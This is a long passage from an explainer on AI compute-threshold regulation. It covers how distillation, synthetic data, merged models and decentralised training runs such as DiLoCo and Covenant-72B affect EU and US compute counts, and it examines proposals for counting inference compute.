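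According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. Both are small models for tasks such as classifying text, so these percentages may not hold for today's assistants. Developers of leading models use distillation too. Meta trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one, Behemoth.

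Generating synthetic data can also take substantial compute. Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 with OpenAI's GPT-4o took about 25% as much compute as pre-training, though Epoch AI calls this a relatively extreme case. Kimi K2's developers had models create entire practice environments, including tools, tasks and marking schemes. A rule written for text samples doesn't clearly cover that work.

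When a model is trained on synthetic data, the count could include the compute used to train the model that generated the data, to run that model, and to train the new one. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that Recital 111 includes synthetic data generation, but they recommend excluding the compute behind data that other developers could reuse, because a company can store such data and train any number of models on it, as it could with text written by people. They also point to practical problems. UltraFeedback, a dataset used to teach models which answers people prefer, contains the output of 17 models, many from companies that don't disclose their compute. One developer may keep one in ten generated answers and another only one in a hundred, so similar datasets can take very different amounts of compute to produce. Companies that generate their own data could also end up with higher counts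 than companies that buy it.

As a compromise, the European Commission requires providers to count the compute used to generate synthetic data if the data is not publicly accessible. They can leave it out if the data is public, because such data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. A provider just above the threshold could therefore lower its count by publishing its synthetic data, though most companies would hesitate because their competitors could then use it.

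Counts of training compute also mostly leave out reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. A developer may need millions of model-written responses to train one. Several AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and OpenAI's researchers credited their result partly to reward models, according to Epoch AI. The European Commission excludes the compute used to train reward models. Erben and colleagues would count the compute used to run a finished reward model while another model trains on its scores, but would count the compute used to train the reward model only if the two models improved each other in a loop. A developer can therefore use a lot of compute to build a better reward model without adding much to the official count for the model that learns from it.

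### One student, three counts

An example shows how much the choice of rule matters. A company has a teacher model that took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It uses 2 × 10^23 FLOP generating synthetic data with the teacher, then 3 × 10^23 FLOP training a student model.

These amounts are realistic. Training a 10-billion-parameter student on 5 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10 billion × 5 trillion = 3 × 10^23 FLOP. If the teacher has 200 billion parameters, it uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP to generate each token, so 2 × 10^23 FLOP is enough for about 500 billion tokens.

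The student's training compute could be any of three totals:

Its own training: 3 × 10^23 FLOP

With the writing of the data: 3 × 10^23 + 2 × 10^23 = 5 × 10^23 FLOP

With the teacher's training as well: 5 × 10^23 + 2 × 10^25 = 2.05 × 10^25 FLOP

All three exceed the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, but only the last exceeds the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

| Rule | What it adds to the student's own training | Student's count |
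|---|---|---|
| Erben and colleagues, reusable synthetic text | Nothing | 3 × 10^23 |
| Erben and colleagues, if the teacher supplies logits instead | Running the teacher | 5 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, test for a general-purpose model | Nothing | 3 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, test for systemic risk, private data | Writing the data, including discarded samples | 5 × 10^23 |
| European Commission, test for systemic risk, public data | Nothing | 3 × 10^23 |
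| California SB 53, on its plainest reading | Nothing | 3 × 10^23 |
| A count of everything upstream | Writing the data and training the teacher | 2.05 × 10^25 |

The European Commission can arrive at two counts for the same student model because it defines training compute in two ways. For most purposes, including the lower threshold, it counts only compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters. It uses the broader cumulative total to decide whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Both counts leave out the compute used to train the teacher model.

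There are good reasons to leave the teacher's compute out of a student's total. If the company trained ten students, each total would include the teacher's 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although the company used that compute only once. An outside developer that paid for access to the teacher might not know how much compute had gone into it. No one can reliably work out how much of the student's ability came from the teacher, which Erben and colleagues consider exceptionally difficult. Including the teacher's compute would also give a weak student about the same total as its teacher. But leaving it out gives the student a total of only 1.5% of the teacher's, even if the student has inherited a dangerous ability.

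The counting rule in California's SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data or distillation, so a developer could reasonably leave out the compute used for the teacher model and for generating the synthetic data.

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025, and later amended, had a separate rule for distillation. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the student's own compute cost more than $5 million. Such a student would be covered because of its teacher, so nobody would have to add the teacher's operations to the student's total. The student in the example would still fall outside this version because its teacher is too small and its own training would cost only about $375,000 at the prices Heim assumed. At those prices, a student would need about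 4 × 10^24 FLOP of its own to reach $5 million.

### Merged, updated and modified models

A developer can also combine the parameters of existing models. The European Commission would include the compute used to train all the combined weights. Its guidelines don't say how to count merged models that share a base model, but Erben and colleagues say the base should count only once. Suppose a company merges three specialist models, all built on a base that took 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and each specialist took another 5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the base is counted once, the total is 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the systemic-risk threshold. If it is counted separately for each specialist, the total is 2.55 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold.

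The two approaches differ more when a developer enlarges a model by joining several finished ones into a mixture of experts. Erben and colleagues would count only the component with the most compute, because they argue that such a model mainly combines abilities its components already had. If ten components used 10^25 FLOP each, their method would count 10^25 FLOP, while the Commission's rule would count 10^26. Erben and colleagues concede that a developer could hide compute this way, though they had no evidence that it would become common.

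Continuous updating makes it harder to say when one model ends and the next begins. The European Commission treats a model as the same model no matter what its provider does to it after its large pre-training run begins. If a provider starts at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^23 every month, its model crosses the systemic-risk threshold in the fourth month, even if no single update is large.

A different rule applies when another company modifies the model. Under the European Commission's indicative threshold, that company normally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company can neither obtain nor estimate the original figure, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about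 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model is in the systemic-risk class and 3.3 × 10^22 if it is not. The Commission made the rule relative because training a larger model on the same amount of data takes more compute. It acknowledges that few modifications may currently be large enough.

A modification can greatly improve a model's capabilities while using well under a third of the compute used to train the original. The reinforcement learning that raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 10% to 71% used a fifth of the pre-training compute. If an outside company had done the same work on someone else's model, it would have stayed below the indicative one-third threshold. The Commission could still treat the company as a provider, because the underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. But a company that checked only the compute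 threshold would conclude that it had no new duties.

Under the rule, the outcome also depends on who adds the compute. If the original provider adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25 and the provider has to notify the Commission. An outside company adding the same amount would normally not become a provider, because it has used only 22% of the original compute. Erben and colleagues suggested a stricter approach to large-scale post-training by a second company, in which notice would be due once the original training and the enhancement together were reasonably certain to exceed the threshold.

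In another study for the Joint Research Centre, *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) argue that there is no objective point at which an altered model becomes a different one. A regulator could test how the two versions behave, comparing their abilities or their individual answers. It could also use cheaper proxies, such as the compute or data used for fine-tuning, once experiments had shown how well these predict changes in behaviour. Direct testing could detect a small modification that made a model much better at, for instance, answering questions about chemical weapons. Pacchiardi and colleagues leave policymakers to decide how much change should make a model count as new.

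### How much capability a FLOP buys

Even with clear rules about which operations to count, a compute total doesn't correspond to a fixed level of performance, because better architectures, data and training methods let developers reach the same performance with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to predict text equally well had halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

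At the central rate, performance that once took 10^25 FLOP would take about 1.3 × 10^24 two years later. The figure would be 3.6 × 10^23 at the fast end of the interval and 3 × 10^24 at the slow end. A regulator adjusting its threshold for efficiency would therefore have to choose within an eightfold range. The estimate also covers only text prediction, so it is of little use for judging gains from reinforcement learning.

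Better measurements would be expensive, because researchers would have to repeat very large training runs with and without each improvement. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators could fund targeted experiments of this kind. They believe that training compute has grown faster than efficiency, though they are highly uncertain about this, and that developers generally use what they save to train larger models. If so, the leading models will usually still be among the largest, even as much smaller models gain the abilities of older ones.

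Epoch AI inferred that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker OpenAI model, though OpenAI has not published either figure. This is probably because OpenAI got better returns from more post-training on a smaller model than from another very large pre-training run. If so, a regulator that ranked the two models by training compute would have put the weaker one first.

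Small models can improve sharply on narrow tasks. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, models once needed about 34 billion parameters to score 80%. Erben and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data raised its score from 45% to 68%, using about 2% of the original training compute. A model with 125 million parameters reached 63%. Smaller models still appear to lack the flexibility to reason across many subjects, so these results are better evidence about specialised abilities than about general ones.

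Policymakers could account for more efficient pre-training by updating their thresholds from time to time, but researchers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind doubt that this will be enough, because the mix of training methods is changing too. The value of reasoning training, for example, may depend on the strength of the base model and the quality of the reward model, and nobody has a good account of how these interact.

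### Hooker's critique and the replies

In 2024, Sara Hooker argued that compute thresholds oversimplify the problem and may do little to reduce real risks. Erben and colleagues summarise her case as five objections and answer each one.

Her main objection is that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and getting harder to predict, since smaller models often outperform larger ones. Erben and colleagues accept that efficiency gains will lead to this, but reply that the threshold need not catch every case because the Commission can designate smaller models. That works only if someone notices those models by other means, as with Heim's first filter.

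Hooker also objects that neither 10^25 nor 10^26 has a clear scientific justification. Erben and colleagues agree that regulators should explain their choices, and propose setting the threshold so that it captures a limited number of the most compute-intensive models. That would give the number a clear purpose, but it doesn't justify either of the existing figures. The Commission's lower threshold shows how much such numbers depend on judgement. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, records that the draft proposed 10^22 FLOP. The Commission raised this to 10^23 after deciding that several of its reference models, which non-commercial groups had trained purely for research, were unrepresentative.

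Hooker complains that the rules don't specify how to treat newer architectures or quantisation, the use of less precise numbers to save computation. Erben and colleagues answer that the hardware method works for any architecture, and they propose conventions for the design method. But they acknowledge that chip records can't separate the compute of different processes sharing a chip, and that a developer has no hardware records for another company's model that it uses over the internet. Both limits matter when a rule counts some kinds of compute and excludes others.

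The fourth objection is that a fixed threshold quickly becomes obsolete. In response, Erben and colleagues propose that a dedicated expert body review it continuously.

Hooker's remaining objection is that training compute leaves out data quality and optimisation techniques, which often account for gains in capability. Erben and colleagues reply that regulators can adjust the threshold for these improvements, but they also warn against lowering it to catch efficient models, because a lower threshold would bring in many older and less capable ones. They add that adjustment would fail altogether if developers kept reusing the same base models and improved them through post-training that used little compute, since capability could then rise substantially while total compute barely changed. They saw no sign of this in 2025 and cited the continued growth in training compute. But that growth shows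 only that developers were still using more compute, and R1-Zero had already improved greatly with a comparatively small addition.

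## How decentralised training affects detection and responsibility

The counting rules described so far assume that one developer trains the model and keeps the records. But developers can spread a training run over many sites, which may have different owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) argues that policy discussions often confuse two versions of this. In distributed training, one company coordinates a run across several of its data centres. In decentralised training, many independent owners contribute machines to one run over the internet, and its supporters hope eventually to do without any central coordinator.

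Companies link their own data centres mainly because of electricity. The largest training runs in 2025 drew well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households use, and Kryś and colleagues cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this much power is hard to find in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4.5 across more than one data centre, as Google has Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a possible 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, but says companies will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

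Splitting a training run across several sites owned by one company changes little for a compute threshold. An inspector who visited only one site would underestimate the run's compute, but the company has the logs from every site, can add up the chip-hours and is clearly the developer. When the sites have many owners, it is harder to find the records and to determine who is responsible.

### Why ordinary training needs fast links

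To train a large model quickly, developers usually run several copies of it at once, a method called data parallelism. Each copy processes a different share of the data and computes a gradient, a list of suggested adjustments, one for each parameter. The copies then average their gradients and apply the result, so they all start the next step with identical parameters.

A model with 10 billion parameters therefore has a gradient of 10 billion numbers. At 32 bits, or four bytes, per number, each copy has to send

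10 billion × 4 bytes = 40 GB

at every step. Inside a data centre, links carry hundreds of gigabits per second and a step can take less than a second. A typical home connection uploads about 60 megabits per second, so sending 40 GB would take an hour and a half. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training a model like DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters, in this way over home connections would take about 5,000 years.

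Ordinary training also depends on every machine finishing each step, so one slow or broken chip delays all the others. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Meta could replace a faulty chip and resume from a saved copy of the model. When training uses volunteers' computers, someone may switch one off every few minutes, and a run that had to restart each time would make almost no progress.

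### The DiLoCo algorithm

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, reduced the need for communication by letting each group of machines train alone for a long time before comparing results. DiLoCo stands for Distributed Low-Communication training. Each participant, or worker, can be a single server or a whole cluster. One round has five steps:

1. Every worker receives a copy of the shared model, whose parameters are θ.
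2. Worker i trains its copy on its own data for H steps, often several hundred, without contacting the others. Its parameters are now θ_i.
3. It subtracts the new parameters from the shared ones: Δ_i = θ − θ_i.
4. The workers average these differences: Δ = (Δ_1 + Δ_2 + … + Δ_k) / k, where k is the number of workers.
5. A second procedure, the outer optimiser, uses Δ to update the shared model, and the next round begins.

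The simplest outer update is θ_new = θ − α × Δ, where α sets the size of the step. Suppose one parameter starts at 2.0, and two workers finish local training with values of 1.6 and 1.8. The differences from the starting value are 0.4 and 0.2, so Δ, their average, is 0.3. With α = 1, the new shared value is 1.7. DiLoCo's outer optimiser also carries over some of the movement from earlier rounds, which worked better in the experiments than simple averaging.

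Douillard and colleagues tested the method mainly on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight workers that exchanged results every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity, a measure of prediction error, of 15.02. Ordinary training with the same amount of data and compute reached 15.30 and required communication 500 times as often. Another version of ordinary training reached 14.72 but took eight times as long. Exchanging results every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

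The largest model in these experiments had 400 million parameters. Later work found that training becomes less efficient as the number of workers grows. According to Epoch AI, going from one worker to eight has about the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, 10,000 workers would need about six times as much compute as a data centre to produce an equally good model. A FLOP threshold would then be stricter on decentralised models, because a run of 10^25 FLOP over 10,000 machines would produce a model roughly as capable as one from a centralised run of 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

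### How much traffic remains

The company Prime Intellect used DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters. Its workers exchanged results every 100 steps and rounded each number to 8 bits, or one byte. Each exchange was therefore 10 GB, and the average was

10 GB ÷ 100 steps = 0.1 GB per step,

compared with 40 GB for ordinary training. The method of averaging can roughly double both figures, but the ratio of 400 stays the same. The 10 GB still has to move all at once, however. INTELLECT-1's machines trained for about 38 minutes and then spent about eight minutes exchanging results, so they were computing about 82% of the time.

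Newer methods send less data. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used SparseLoCo to train a much larger model. SparseLoCo divides most of the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block takes 64 × 14 = 896 bits. At full precision, it would take 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits, or 146 times as many. Each worker stores what it doesn't send and adds most of it to the next round. In the Covenant-72B run, the machines trained for 20 minutes between exchanges and each exchange took about 70 seconds, so they were computing 94.5% of the time. Streaming DiLoCo instead sends one part of the model at a time while training continues.

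With DiLoCo and SparseLoCo, each worker still needs enough memory for the entire model, which for Covenant-72B meant at least eight Nvidia B200 data-centre chips. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) instead divided a model's layers into seven stages and put each stage on different machines, so owners of consumer graphics cards could take part. The machines have to pass intermediate results from stage to stage, which is normally too much data for a home connection, but Agora compresses them about a hundredfold.

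Researchers are also adapting these methods to later phases of training. *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes* (2026) reports that compressing both kinds of traffic increased training speed over slow links more than 40-fold when fine-tuning or further training existing open models, with no loss of quality. Building on an existing model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, so decentralised fine-tuning could produce capable models sooner than decentralised pre-training.

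### The runs so far

The table lists the main decentralised pre-training runs. The compute figures come from the formula 6 × P × D. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question, so random guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Parameters and tokens | Training compute | Participants | Quality | Position against EU thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect, 2024) | 10 billion; 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Up to 14 approved nodes, with 112 H100s | 32.7% on MMLU | Below 10^23; 0.6% of 10^25 |
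| Consilience 40B, first run (Nous Research, 2025) | 40 billion; 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors | 24.2% on MMLU | Above 10^23; 2.9% of 10^25 |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI, 2026) | 72 billion; 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | At least 70, with no approval needed | 67.1% on MMLU | Above 10^23; 4.8% of 10^25 |
| Pluralis-8B (Pluralis Research, 2026) | 8.6 billion; 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 330 nodes, with no approval needed | Training loss close to a centralised run | Below 10^23; 0.3% of 10^25 |

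Nous Research trained Consilience on Psyche, its network for pooling compute. Consilience scored no better than guessing on MMLU, although the version Lidin and colleagues tested came from an unfinished project. Covenant-72B did much better, scoring slightly above the 65.6% of Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in its own data centres on nearly twice as many tokens. Covenant did worse than Llama 2 on some other tests, such as HellaSwag (80.6% against 84.3%).

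The comparison between Covenant and Llama 2 doesn't isolate the effect of training over the internet, because Llama 2 dates from 2023 and the two models learned from different data. Lidin and colleagues themselves think data and training recipes explain most of the differences. Avraham and colleagues made a closer comparison by tracking Pluralis-8B's training loss alongside that of a centralised reference run. The two losses stayed close, but the volunteers' machines processed only 63% as many tokens per unit of computing power as a cluster of H100s.

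Covenant AI's claim to the largest run is disputed. 0G Labs (2026) announced that in July 2025 it had trained a model with 107 billion parameters over ordinary connections of one gigabit per second. Training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. A model of that size would pass 10^23 FLOP after about 156 billion tokens and 10^25 FLOP after about 15.6 trillion. Epoch AI's range for the runs before Covenant goes up to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant may not have been the largest by compute either.

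For its next model, INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect used the internet for reinforcement learning instead. More than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used the attempts to update an existing 32-billion-parameter model. This suits slow connections because a machine can keep generating attempts with a slightly outdated copy of the model. Independent tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues say the cause could be a general problem with reinforcement learning methods. Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

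### How far decentralised training could grow

Epoch AI found that the compute used in decentralised training runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while compute at the frontier was growing about fivefold a year. At the end of 2025, the largest decentralised runs still used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest centralised ones. Epoch AI calculates that decentralised runs would take five and a half years to catch up if both trends continued, and doubts that they will do so this decade.

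A decentralised model could cross a legal threshold long before that. Covenant-72B used about one twenty-first of the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP. At 20-fold growth a year, a successor would reach that threshold around spring 2027.

Limited bandwidth probably won't prevent much larger decentralised training runs. Epoch AI estimates that INTELLECT-1's contributors could have trained a model eight times larger by sending updates to the model as 4-bit numbers and leaving out three-quarters of them. Developers usually increase training data in proportion to model size, so such a run would use about 64 times as much compute. Epoch AI warns that nobody has tested all the available techniques together at scale, and it expects some to fail.

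Finding enough machines is harder. Epoch AI put the speed of Covenant AI's network at 9 × 10^17 FLOP/s, at which 10^25 operations would take about four months. However, the settings that Lidin and colleagues report imply a much lower speed for Covenant-72B. Each participant processed about 11.8 million tokens per round, and an average of 16.9 participants contributed. A round took about 1,270 seconds, so

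6 × 72 billion × 11.8 million × 16.9 ÷ 1,270 ≈ 7 × 10^16 FLOP/s.

At that speed, 10^25 operations would take more than four years. The spring 2027 date therefore assumes that far more machines join.

Epoch AI used two earlier networks to estimate how much computing power decentralised training might attract. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s at its peak. A network that trained a model at this speed for 100 days would perform about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the EU threshold. But protein simulation is a very different kind of computation, and Kryś and colleagues warn against applying the figure directly to AI. The other network is Bitcoin, whose equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same amount spent on AI chips and buildings could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. People buy Bitcoin equipment because it earns them money, so the comparison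 depends on decentralised training becoming profitable too.

From these cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised runs could grow 50- to 5,000-fold, and that the current growth could last three to six years. These estimates are hard to reconcile, because growth of 20-fold a year would reach that range in only 1.3 to 2.8 years. Even the low end, 50 times Covenant's compute, is 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so on these estimates decentralised developers could exceed the EU threshold without getting near the frontier.

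### What regulators and cloud companies can see

The FLOP total of a decentralised run is as well defined as that of any other. For a public project, anyone can estimate it by multiplying the published numbers of parameters and tokens. Estimating it from the hardware used is much less practical. During the 40 days of Pluralis-8B's training, for example, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, and their chips differed in speed.

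Some runs also reject part of the work. In an average round of Covenant-72B's training, 24.4 participants submitted updates, but a validator program that checked their quality used updates from only 16.9. If all the participants did the same amount of work, counting the rejected updates would raise the compute total by 44%, which is more than the 30% error that the European Commission allows in a provider's estimate. The Commission usually counts compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, and the rejected updates contributed nothing. However, it also counts compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, so there is a case for counting rejected updates as well.

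Detection is harder than counting because each cloud company or site hosts only a small part of the run. If 70 participants had shared Covenant's training equally, each would have performed about 7 × 10^21 operations. That is one-fifteenth of the EU's lower threshold, although the whole run used almost five times that threshold. A participant needed only eight chips, and a company that rents out eight chips has no reason to suspect they are part of a large training run.

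*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates monitoring through cloud companies' billing records as ready for use. But each company's records cover only its own customers, and not machines that people own themselves. Software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy in tests where customers cooperate, but its accuracy falls when a training run uses several providers. Electricity use can reveal a large data centre, but a server in an office or a graphics card at home uses too little to stand out.

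Monitoring that looks for training may also miss much of the compute used in reinforcement learning, because a machine generating attempts at problems looks to an outside observer like one running a finished model for customers. In the training of INTELLECT-2, the machines that generated attempts used four times as much compute as those that updated the model.

Kryś and colleagues are most concerned about compute structuring, in which a developer divides a run among cloud providers so that no single provider sees enough to report it. Methods like DiLoCo make this more practical because the parts of the run need to communicate only occasionally. Detection would probably require providers to share information about their customers, which few have reason to do unless a law requires it. Kryś and colleagues don't know how likely developers are to try compute structuring, and none of the runs in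 the table is an example, since all of them were public.

Public runs are easier for a regulator to detect, because a project that wants strangers to contribute machines has to advertise. Pluralis also provided a public dashboard. The regulator can learn that such a run exists and how large it will be, though perhaps not who is taking part. Covenant's figure of 70 participants counts identifiers on a blockchain, a shared public record. An identifier can change owners, so the true number may be higher. A private group that already has enough machines doesn't need to advertise, and a regulator may find out about its run only when the group releases the model, or not at all.

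### Who is the developer?

Covenant-72B generates language and took more than 10^23 FLOP to train, so it meets the Commission's indicative criterion for a general-purpose model. If it is on the EU market, it already matters who is responsible for meeting a provider's duties.

For Covenant-72B, the best candidate to hold responsible is Covenant AI. Its staff designed the model with academic colleagues, chose the data, set the target number of tokens, fine-tuned the chat version outside the network and published the results. The other participants supplied compute in exchange for rewards. They had about as much influence over the model as a cloud company has over a customer's model, so it would make little sense to ask each of them for a risk assessment.

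Responsibility for Pluralis-8B is less clear. Avraham and colleagues write that no single entity owns or orchestrates the cluster and that no party ever has all of the model's parameters. But one gatekeeper program admits every machine and assigns it to a stage, and Pluralis hosts the services that monitor the run and save copies of the model. A regulator could reasonably conclude that Pluralis developed the model, even if volunteers trained it.

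As of 2025, according to Kryś and colleagues, no project had achieved full decentralisation, though some had made it an explicit goal. Technical work towards it continues. *SPICE* (2026) describes a method in which machines exchange small parts of their updates directly with several peers, so training doesn't need a central server to average the results. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a way to train and run a model without anyone ever assembling it in one place. If the participants also chose the design and the data collectively, it would be hard to identify a developer.

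Such a model would also be difficult to shut down. A company can't take back a model's parameters once it has published them. But anyone who wants to run the model for many users still needs a large cluster, which a government can find. A network of independent machines has no such cluster, and if one machine stops, the others can reorganise and continue. Some supporters of decentralised AI acknowledge this "no off-switch" problem, but Kryś and colleagues found no clear solution.

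### Where the legal duties could fall

For existing projects, a regulator could count the compute of the whole run and make its coordinator responsible. The Commission's rule for merged models already comes close to this, because it counts the compute used for every model in the merge. DiLoCo with a single round is a form of merging, since the workers train their copies separately and average them once at the end. If a developer has to count every copy in that case, it would be odd to let it leave out most of them just because the run averages them a hundred times.

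The coordinator is a good choice because it has the necessary information in advance. Covenant AI set a token target before it knew who would take part, and when fewer machines joined than expected, it extended the training schedule to reach the target. It could have given a regulator a good estimate of the total compute, though not the exact date the run would end. A coordinator can also stop admitting machines or change the data if an evaluation reveals a problem during training.

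A duty on coordinators works less well when the coordinator is a group of volunteers with no legal entity, or when a network has no coordinator. It would also discourage small projects if regulators applied it too broadly. Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralised AI is good overall, but they point out that it could reduce the power of a few large companies and let people train models on private data without handing the data over. They also suggest that governments may not need to intervene if decentralised models stay well behind the frontier and defences against misuse keep improving. The largest known decentralised runs are at about a twentieth of the systemic-risk threshold, so regulators still have some time to see whether those conditions hold.

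Another option is to place duties on whoever releases the model or offers access to it. This doesn't require the regulator to discover the training run, and it suits the EU's definition, in which a provider places a model on the market. But duties that begin at release come too late to prevent theft during training or, if the group publishes the parameters, to stop others from copying them. A network that keeps the model in pieces never publishes its parameters, so the duty would have to fall on whoever sells or hosts access. Duties that depend on a developer's revenue may not apply to a volunteer project.

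Neither approach deals with a group that hides its training run and keeps the model for itself. For such cases, Kryś and colleagues recommend more work on customer checks, workload monitoring and mechanisms built into chips, but say progress is too slow. Ansari reports that chip-level counting has no working prototype, and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment.

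Kryś and colleagues still expect compute to matter, because low-communication methods change where the computation happens without reducing how much of it a model needs. Large companies can also adopt any useful technique and will have far more chips to use it on. Export controls could therefore remain effective, and Kryś and colleagues suggest governments pay more attention to memory speed and to the links between chips within a server, which a slow internet connection can't replace.

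## Wider compute counts: inference, hardware capacity and cost

A regulator that finds training compute too narrow a measure could also count the compute a model uses to answer questions, look at how much hardware a customer can use, or base the threshold on cost. All of these can be measured without testing the model, which is much of the appeal of training compute.

### One score for training and inference

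Ellis-Mohr and colleagues argue that policymakers who leave inference out of the count will underestimate what models can do. They suggest a weighted sum of logarithms:

C_OOM = a × log(C_tr) + b × log(C_inf)

Here C_tr is training compute, C_inf is inference compute, and a and b are weights. OOM stands for orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. With base-10 logarithms, multiplying training compute by ten adds a to the score, and multiplying inference compute by ten adds b. Simply adding C_tr and C_inf would be useless for a single task, because even a very long answer would barely change the total.

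Ellis-Mohr and colleagues call the formula imperfect and give no values for the weights. Ord's rule of thumb, which counts a tenfold increase in inference as 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pre-training, implies a = 1 and b = 0.7.

Two hypothetical models illustrate the formula. The larger has 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, and normally gives answers of a thousand tokens. The smaller has 50 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, but reasons for a million tokens before it answers. In the last column, the larger model also generates a million tokens.

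| | Larger model, short answer | Smaller model, long answer | Larger model, long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.8 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Inference compute per answer (FLOP) | 4 × 10^14 | 10^17 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Logarithm of training compute | 25.26 | 24.48 | 25.26 |
| Logarithm of inference compute | 14.60 | 17.00 | 17.60 |
| Score with b = 0.7 | 35.48 | 36.38 | 37.58 |
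| Score with b = 0.2 | 28.18 | 27.88 | 28.78 |

With b = 0.7, the smaller model's long answer beats the larger model's short one by 0.9 points, equivalent to about eight times the training compute. If b is below about 0.32, the larger model's short answer wins. Ord's range for the exchange rate puts b between 0.5 and 1, where the smaller model would win, but b could be much lower for tasks that gain little from longer reasoning.

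Ellis-Mohr and colleagues' theory also gives a reason to doubt that one value of b fits every task. If a model completes a skill with probability r at each reasoning step, its chance of success within t steps is 1 − (1 − r)^t. When r is 10%, going from 10 steps to 100 raises the chance from 65% to almost 100%. When r is 0.1%, the same increase raises it only from 1% to 10%, and when r is zero because the model never learned the skill, extra steps don't help.

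A law would also have to define C_inf as the inference compute used for one task. If C_inf included the compute for every task a model performs, a billion short answers would raise the larger model's score to 41.8 (with b = 0.7) without making any of those answers better.

### Ord's two thresholds

Ord objects to adding inference to the count because current thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and the new total would regulate dangerous uses of them. In the table, the larger model's score rises by 2.1 points without any change to the model. If the legal threshold were 36, its developer could sell short answers freely but would come under the law when a customer asked for a long one. A regulator could instead use the longest run the provider allows, but a downloadable model has no such limit.

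Ord's alternative has two training thresholds. The higher one would cover every system with more than 10^26 FLOP of pre-training. The lower one, for example 10^24, would cover only systems post-trained to benefit from a lot of inference. The regulator would not have to measure inference. The condition on post-training makes sense because many older techniques for using extra inference compute stop helping after a certain point. Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times the normal amount could make good use of most of it.

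He acknowledges that this rule would be more complex and have fewer clear cutoffs. The post-training condition would be especially hard to define. DeepSeek's R1-Zero would clearly meet it, since reinforcement learning taught it to reason at length. A model fine-tuned on a few thousand examples of another model's reasoning is a less clear case. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues point out that training a model to use more inference can take very little data and compute. Someone could therefore add this training to an open model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and create a system above the lower threshold. Under the EU's one-third guideline, that person would normally not become the provider.

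The condition may also exclude fewer models over time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that reason before they answer. If nearly every new general-purpose model is trained to do this, Ord's rule becomes a 10^24 threshold in practice. At the chip price Heim assumed, a training run of that size costs about $1.25 million, so the rule would cover many developers far from the frontier.

### Caputo's count of development and deployment

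Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, suggests counting all the compute used to develop and deploy a model. Because people use closed models through the cloud, cloud companies could track inference compute. If it reached a set level above the model's training compute, the cloud company would report it to the regulator, unless the use was authorised or came from a trusted customer. The regulator could then investigate.

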